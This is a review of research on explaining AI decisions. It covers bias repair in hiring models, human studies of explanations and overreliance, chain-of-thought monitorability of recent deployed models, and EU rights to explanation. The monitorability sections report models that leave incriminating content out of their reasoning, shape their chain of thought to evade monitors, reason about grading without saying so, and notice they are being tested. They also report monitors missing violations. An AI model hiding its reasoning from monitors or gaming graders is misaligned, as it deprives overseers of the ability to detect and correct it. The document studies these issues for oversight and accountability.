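In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) present SHIFT, a method that finds the sparse features contributing to a classifier's decisions. A person then examines what each feature responds to and switches off those that should be irrelevant. In an example from the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a classifier predicts whether somebody is a doctor or a nurse, and the person might switch off a feature that detects feminine pronouns. Marks and colleagues report that the classifier generalised better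 after the irrelevant features were switched off.

The explanation here shows which of the classifier's features to remove, while testing its outputs could show only that it treats men and women differently. Deleting the pronouns from the text would be simpler, but names and other details would still reveal a person's gender. SHIFT can deal with these details too, but only if the dictionary has features for them.

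### Repairing hiring decisions

The strongest evidence that internal methods can reduce bias comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked language models to decide which candidates to interview, and changed the names on real CVs to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

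In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gap between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having these commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all conditions, the biases favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

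The models' written reasoning showed no sign of bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning, changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed. The reasoning did not mention race or gender as a factor in any of these cases. Anyone who relied on the written explanations would have concluded that the instructions against bias were working.

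To repair the bias, Karvonen and Marks calculated a model's average internal vectors for texts about, for example, Black and White people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u for race. They then moved every vector v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the vector's position along the direction. If the average positions were 2 and 6, the midpoint would be 4, and the model would process every candidate as if their position were 4. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and word piece. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

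The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all, for all four open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks tested. It had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU exam questions fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar repair. They roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models by removing part of the models' internal representation of race, but the repair worked poorly when prompts were worded differently. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from short artificial texts, yet their edit worked on real CVs, which suggests that it depends less on wording.

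Finding this bias didn't require an explanation, and only tests of the outputs could show that the repair had worked. But it would be hard to achieve the same result without changing the model's internals. An employer could remove names from CVs, or run each application with several names and average the decisions. Neither would help when a college reveals a candidate's race. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the same edit, calculated from texts that stated or signalled race in other ways, greatly reduced the gap.

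An employer who uses a commercial model through its interface cannot apply the edit. The edit also works only for attributes that someone has chosen in advance. Karvonen and Marks considered two racial groups and two genders, so their edit would probably not correct a preference for formal writing.

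## Studies of how people use explanations

Pruthi and colleagues had three graduate students judge their manipulated highlights, which is too few to show how people in general use explanations. Larger experiments measure one or more of these outcomes:

- whether people can predict the model's answers to new inputs (simulatability)
- whether people make better decisions with the model's help
- whether people rely on the model only when it is right. Researchers call accepting wrong advice "overreliance".

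An explanation can improve people's opinion of a model without improving their decisions. The table below uses invented numbers. In it, people judge 100 claims with the help of a model that judges 70 of them correctly. Anyone who rejects the model's verdict gives the opposite one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (of 70) | 50 | 59 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 30) | 12 | 21 |
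| Correct final answers (of 100) | 68 | 68 |
| Average trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.2 |

When shown explanations, people accepted more of the model's verdicts, both correct and incorrect. They gained nine correct answers where the model was right and lost nine where it was wrong. They also trusted the model more, but would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

The same behaviour would look like a success with a more accurate model. If the model were right about 90 claims and people accepted correct and wrong verdicts at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the number of correct answers from about 70 to 79. A study that reported only this gain could not show whether the explanations had helped people spot mistakes or had just made them more likely to accept any verdict.

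### Predicting a model

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help one language model predict another. An earlier experiment with people, Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), had less clear results. In it, 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of classifiers for two tasks: labeling excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and guessing from personal details whether somebody earned more than $50,000.

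In the test with new inputs, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the test with edited inputs, they saw an input and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The model was right on half of the test inputs, so students could not do well just by giving the true label.

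Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME scores words or personal details, and Anchor gives a short rule that nearly always leads to the same answer. Prototype explanations show a similar known example, and decision-boundary explanations show a few edits that would change the answer. The fifth kind combined all four. Ten students later took the tests again with the other task and a different kind of explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same data grouped first by task and then by test.

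| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, the one for LIME on income and the one for prototypes on edited inputs. Chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because no group repeated the test without explanations.

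No method clearly helped with the film reviews, the only language task. LIME had the best scores in most of ERASER's deletion tests, but here it raised accuracy on reviews by only one point. This suggests that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model better, though the two results don't directly contradict each other because they come from different models.

The students also rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal found no sign that these ratings predicted how much an explanation helped with edited inputs. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, although those explanations did not clearly improve their predictions.

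*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that other studies have also had mixed results. In one, highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. In another, highlights based on attention or deletion were useful when people predicted the answer from the explanation alone. This task is easier because an explanation can give away the answer without showing how the model reached it.

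### Deciding with a model's help

Someone who can predict a model may still make poor decisions with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulates eight earlier studies in which explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In all eight, the model alone was more accurate than people using it. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. As in the invented case of the better model, people could have improved by accepting more of the model's advice.

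Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlights in the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

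In every condition, people working with the model were more accurate than people alone or the model alone. But showing explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the net change was small, much as in the invented table.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests one reason. If a review starts with praise and ends with criticism, highlighting only the praise may lead a reader to stop there and miss the criticism. Overreliance was lower when the highlights also marked words supporting the opposite verdict. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues tried showing both sides only when the model had low confidence, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

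Language models can write persuasive arguments for wrong answers, which may make overreliance worse. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with search engines as fact-checking aids in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. People relied too much on the language model when its explanation was factually wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes are costly. A factually wrong explanation may still be a faithful report of the model's mistaken reasoning.

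### Explaining why a model is uncertain

If an argument for the verdict makes people too trusting, an explanation of the model's uncertainty might make them more careful. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, found that professional fact-checkers need explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and gaps in the information. A certainty score of 31% gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't show them what to check.

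Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE, which explains a model's uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. It starts by measuring the uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gives to three labels (supported, refuted and neutral):

uncertainty = −Σ P(label) × ln P(label)

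The result is 0 when the model assigns one label a probability of 1, and 1.10 when it assigns all three labels the same probability. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94.

CLUE then uses the weights of one attention head to find pairs of phrases that seem to matter for the answer, such as a phrase in the claim and one in the evidence. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty. A second version of CLUE, with "steering", also shifts the model's attention towards these phrases while it writes.

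Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness by adapting Siegel and colleagues' correlation test to use the change in the model's uncertainty after each word was inserted, instead of the change in its probabilities. On claims from professional fact-checking websites, the correlation for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, was −0.080 with an ordinary prompt, 0.089 with CLUE and 0.102 with steering. CLUE improves on the ordinary prompt, but a correlation of 0.1 is still weak.

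Twelve people then ranked the three kinds of explanation for 40 claims. Two of the three explanations for each claim came from CLUE and one from the ordinary prompt, so random rankings would put a CLUE explanation first 66.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE's explanations came first about twice as often as those from the ordinary prompt, which is about what chance would produce. For overall quality, a CLUE explanation came first 67.8% of the time. The figures for helpfulness (73.0%) and for avoiding redundancy (76.2%) are slightly better.

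The raters also agreed very little. Of the 20 published agreement values, 18 are below 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Sun and colleagues see signs of a trade-off because the version with steering was more faithful but ranked slightly lower for overall quality. But the difference between the average ranks, 1.925 and 1.908, is negligible, and steering ranked higher for helpfulness.

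### Explanations next to the evidence

None of the twelve raters had to decide whether to rely on the model. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied that decision with 208 crowdworkers, who all judged the same eight claims. For each claim, they saw Qwen2.5-14B's verdict and its certainty. The verdict was wrong for four of the claims, and the certainty was below 50% for four.

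One group of participants saw CLUE explanations of the model's uncertainty, and another saw explanations that argued for its verdict. The control group saw only a sentence that restated the verdict and the certainty. All participants could open two evidence documents and had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
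|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate choices | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The row for appropriate choices, calculated from the two rows above it, covers both accepting a correct verdict and declining a wrong one. The three groups did almost equally well on this measure. Sun's thesis, which reprints the study, reports that the differences in overreliance were not significant (p = 0.307). However, whether the verdict was correct had a large effect on whether participants accepted it (partial η² = 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1). Participants could often tell good advice from bad, but neither kind of explanation made them measurably better at it.

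Participants still found the explanations more helpful than the control sentence, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50 for uncertainty and 0.46 for verdicts). As with the students' ratings in 2020, liking an explanation was not associated with better performance.

Warren and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. People accepted wrong verdicts 7 points less often when the explanation was about uncertainty than when it supported the verdict. The researchers had predicted a difference in this direction, and a larger study might confirm it. That study would also need more claims, because eight are too few to show that the results apply to fact-checking in general.

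Participants reported using the evidence more than any other source of information, in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanations. Those who received explanations were less likely to open all the evidence, but they made about as many appropriate choices as the control group. For these claims, the explanations seem to have saved participants some reading with little or no harm to their decisions. This might not hold if an explanation quoted the evidence selectively.

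When participants said they had used the evidence, they accepted the model's verdict 50% of the time, compared with 64% when they said they had not. They may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the verdict, so this difference doesn't prove that evidence makes people more critical. Lower acceptance is an improvement only if the verdicts people reject are incorrect.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped prevent overreliance. They contrast their results with two experiments from 2025, by Kim and colleagues and by Gaole He and colleagues, in which explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. But every group in the new study had access to the evidence, so the study did not test what would happen without it. The kind of explanation could also account for the difference in results, because the new study's explanations quoted the evidence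 and readers could compare the two.

How a system presents its sources may also matter. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources were links to other websites, and participants clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Overreliance was still lower when answers included sources. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened within the task, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim, though they may not have read them. Participants did not know where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of reliability, so a false claim with precise numbers might mislead them.

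The task encouraged people to consider the model's advice. In early trials, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often read the evidence and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. The new question let participants choose "do more research" without penalty, so a fact-checker with a deadline might accept more of the model's verdicts than they did, including wrong ones.

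### The same explanation for two models

None of these experiments varied faithfulness while keeping plausibility fixed. Warren and colleagues compared explanations that differed in content and style, and they edited some by hand to make them complete and consistent. The edits may have made the text easier to use without making it more faithful. Bansal and colleagues included explanations written by experts rather than by the model, but these may also have differed from the model's in quality. So the results do not show whether people benefit from faithfulness itself.

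An unfaithful explanation can help someone check a model's answer. If it quotes the sentence that settles the question, the reader can confirm the answer even if the model relied on something else.

A faithful explanation can also be confusing. One of the eight claims was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, which the model labelled false with 31% certainty. One evidence document contained a denial that a professor had ever made such a claim. According to the uncertainty explanation, this denial raised the model's certainty that the claim was false, but the words "never generate" in the same sentence lowered it. This explanation may accurately describe a model that reacts to matching words, but it is hard to use. One participant in this group called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

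Researchers could isolate faithfulness by showing people the same explanation for two models that give the same answer for different reasons. Zaman and Srivastava created such pairs to evaluate faithfulness tests. Suppose one model calls the claim about the Harwick Bridge "refuted" because of the railway line, and another because of the word "never". For both models, participants would read that the bridge had a railway line until 1958. This explanation is equally plausible for both but faithful only to the model that used the evidence.

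Participants then predict each model's verdict on a new claim, "The Harwick Bridge never carried trains after 1958", which the evidence supports. Participants who believe the explanation would predict "supported", which is correct for the model that uses the evidence but not for the one that reacts to "never". With enough such claims, the difference in participants' accuracy between the two models would measure how much faithfulness helps people predict a model.

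The effect on decisions could be smaller, because participants who can read the evidence might reject the second model's wrong verdict whatever they think of its explanation. The experiment would therefore need a group without access to the evidence. That group would be more like a rejected loan applicant, who usually has no document showing what the right decision would have been.

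## Explanations of deployed systems and the law

Many of the experiments on explanations used small models or models that companies have since replaced. Evidence about the most capable commercial models comes largely from their developers. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

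### Monitorability and faithfulness

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but leaves it out.

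A monitor, usually another language model, answers a narrow question, such as whether the model it checks cheated. One revealing sentence in that model's reasoning can be enough, even if the rest is false. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant because of her postcode and gives her area and her low income as reasons. If her income made no difference, the explanation is partly unfaithful, but a monitor looking for the use of postcodes would still detect that use. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability also depends on the monitor, so a better monitor can increase monitorability without any change in the reasoning.

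OpenAI describes its tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's safety. Astra performed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions resembled the hint test, asking whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. Others concerned the steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it had exploited a flaw in a coding task. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI scored it with

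g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on monitorability at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally also when it saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. Most of the drop for the chain of thought came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. An empty chain of thought is useless to a monitor but contains nothing false, so the drop in monitorability does not measure how much less faithful the reasoning has become.

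Two of the tests are better evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In a test on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change. OpenAI found the same pattern in a test on destructive actions. In both tests, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol even when its reasoning was long. But on the health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did, so a user who saw only the answers would have learned more from Astra.

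### Reasoning that the model can control or do without

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, argues that a model that cannot control what it writes there is less able to hide its reasoning. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 word pieces long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection by monitors.

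These results show that Astra can shape its reasoning when told to, but they do not measure how often it does so unprompted. They still weaken one reason for trusting the reasoning text, because researchers can no longer assume that the model cannot control it.

Astra can also solve harder problems than earlier models without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that it could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the best model tested earlier, the figure was about 6 minutes. Competition maths is a poor guide to lending, but assessing a loan application may well need fewer steps than a 40-minute maths problem. If so, Astra could make the decision without writing any reasoning, and any reasoning it did write might have played no part in the decision.

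OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pre-training and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that, in AISI's own tests, many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

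### Keeping the reasoning from graders

Baker and colleagues found that if the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning can read its chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high score. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that graders not see the chain of thought.

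OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had, by mistake, seen the models' reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. It found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning harder to monitor. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and noted that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

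OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant grading of Astra's reasoning. Yet the model's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Leaving the reasoning ungraded removes one incentive to write misleading text, but it doesn't encourage the model to give a complete account.

Anthropic similarly continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought, according to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). In its *System Card* (May 2026) for a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes reasoned about how its work would be graded, including in training tasks that gave no clear sign of grading. Researchers who examined the model's internal states found that, in a small but non-negligible share of training episodes, it reasoned this way without showing it in the text.

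The two companies' evidence is hard to compare. OpenAI's tests start from something the testers already know, for example that a cue shifted the answers, and measure whether a monitor can detect it. Anthropic compared the text with the model's internal states, a method that can reveal an influence nobody planted, although the labels for those states can be wrong.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, also objects that Anthropic used evaluator models largely from the same family as the model under test. If they share its assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence. The objection also applies to OpenAI, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra.

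### What outsiders can check

The main strength of these reports is that they cover the systems people use. They are also more credible when the results are unfavourable, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own product. But developers choose the tests, and outsiders can rarely repeat them.

Users of many recent models see only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, these models include Claude Opus 4.8 and all the GPT and Gemini models the paper covers. If a summary doesn't mention a hint that was in the prompt, an outside researcher cannot tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

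Invited testers get more access, but it is still limited. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Astra often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

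AISI also worked under a restriction when it tested how well a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could monitor GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full chain of thought only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

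The rise from 19% to 51% resembles people's overreliance on explanations, but that is only one possible cause, since OpenAI did not explain the result or publish the number of cases. The rise also conflicts with OpenAI's finding that monitors generally do much better when they can read the reasoning. The effect of the reasoning seems to depend on the task and the monitor, and outsiders would need both models' full output to find out how.

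### The right to information about automated decisions

Developers' reports are mostly about detecting misbehaviour, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know the reasons for one decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to some of this information since 2018. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The right applies at least to decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

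In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what the information must include. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

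The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be intelligible and to describe what was "actually applied", so a convincing rationale that played no part in the assessment is not enough. This standard is less demanding than faithfulness as NLP researchers define it, since a company can apparently meet it without describing the model's internal computation. For example, "With an income €200 a month higher, you would have passed" describes how the output depends on the input, and anyone with access to the system can check it by running the assessment again with the higher income.

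Such a statement can be true and still omit a decisive factor. When Arcuschin and colleagues changed the stated ethnicity of a janitor applying for a loan, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. A bank could truthfully tell him that a different income would have led to approval, without mentioning ethnicity. That explanation would probably not satisfy the ruling, because the Court also required that people be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. But the bank might not know that ethnicity mattered unless it had tested for it.

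A company cannot avoid the duty just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Courts may therefore be able to obtain evidence about a model that independent researchers cannot get.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used to screen job applicants, assess students or judge creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers many cases that the GDPR does not. It applies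 only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The high-risk systems it covers do not include an ordinary fact-checking system, like the one that judged the claim about the Harwick Bridge.

The Act's original timetable applied Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for the kinds of high-risk system that Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027. Whether it also postponed the right itself is less clear. The European Commission's proposal for the law postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set duties for them, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. An applicant could argue that the right already applies, while a bank could answer that no system on the list counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. In practice, the right will probably be hard to use before December 2027.

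The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This wording is weaker than the Court's in one respect, since it does not explicitly require an explanation of how the system reached its output. A bank could describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision by saying that its loan officer relied mainly on a low score from the system and partly on the applicant's debts, without explaining why the score was low.

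The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support a stricter reading because they state that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Someone who receives a false reason may challenge the wrong thing or see no grounds for a challenge. A false explanation would therefore be hard to defend under Article 86, but courts will have to decide how much a bank may leave out.

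### Whether a model's own account would be enough

A language model's explanation of its own decision can easily be concise and intelligible. In the janitor's case, either explanation would look adequate to someone who had seen only one version of the application, although both left out his ethnicity.

Under the ruling in C-203/22, a model's account of a decision should not be enough by itself. The company has to explain what the system did with the person's data, and a model's text is not reliable evidence of that. The company can still use the text as a draft if someone checks it. Article 86 is less strict, because a bank could use the model's account to describe the main elements of a decision and add its own description of the system's role. But if the account was false, the bank would have given the applicant a false explanation, whether or not it knew.

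A bank that uses a commercial model through an interface may have no access to the model's full reasoning, but it can rerun an application with a different income, postcode or name. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, the bank would need to run each version several times and compare the approval rates. If the rates change with income but not with name, the bank has evidence for the explanation it gives the applicant. The same runs might also show that the model's own explanation was wrong.
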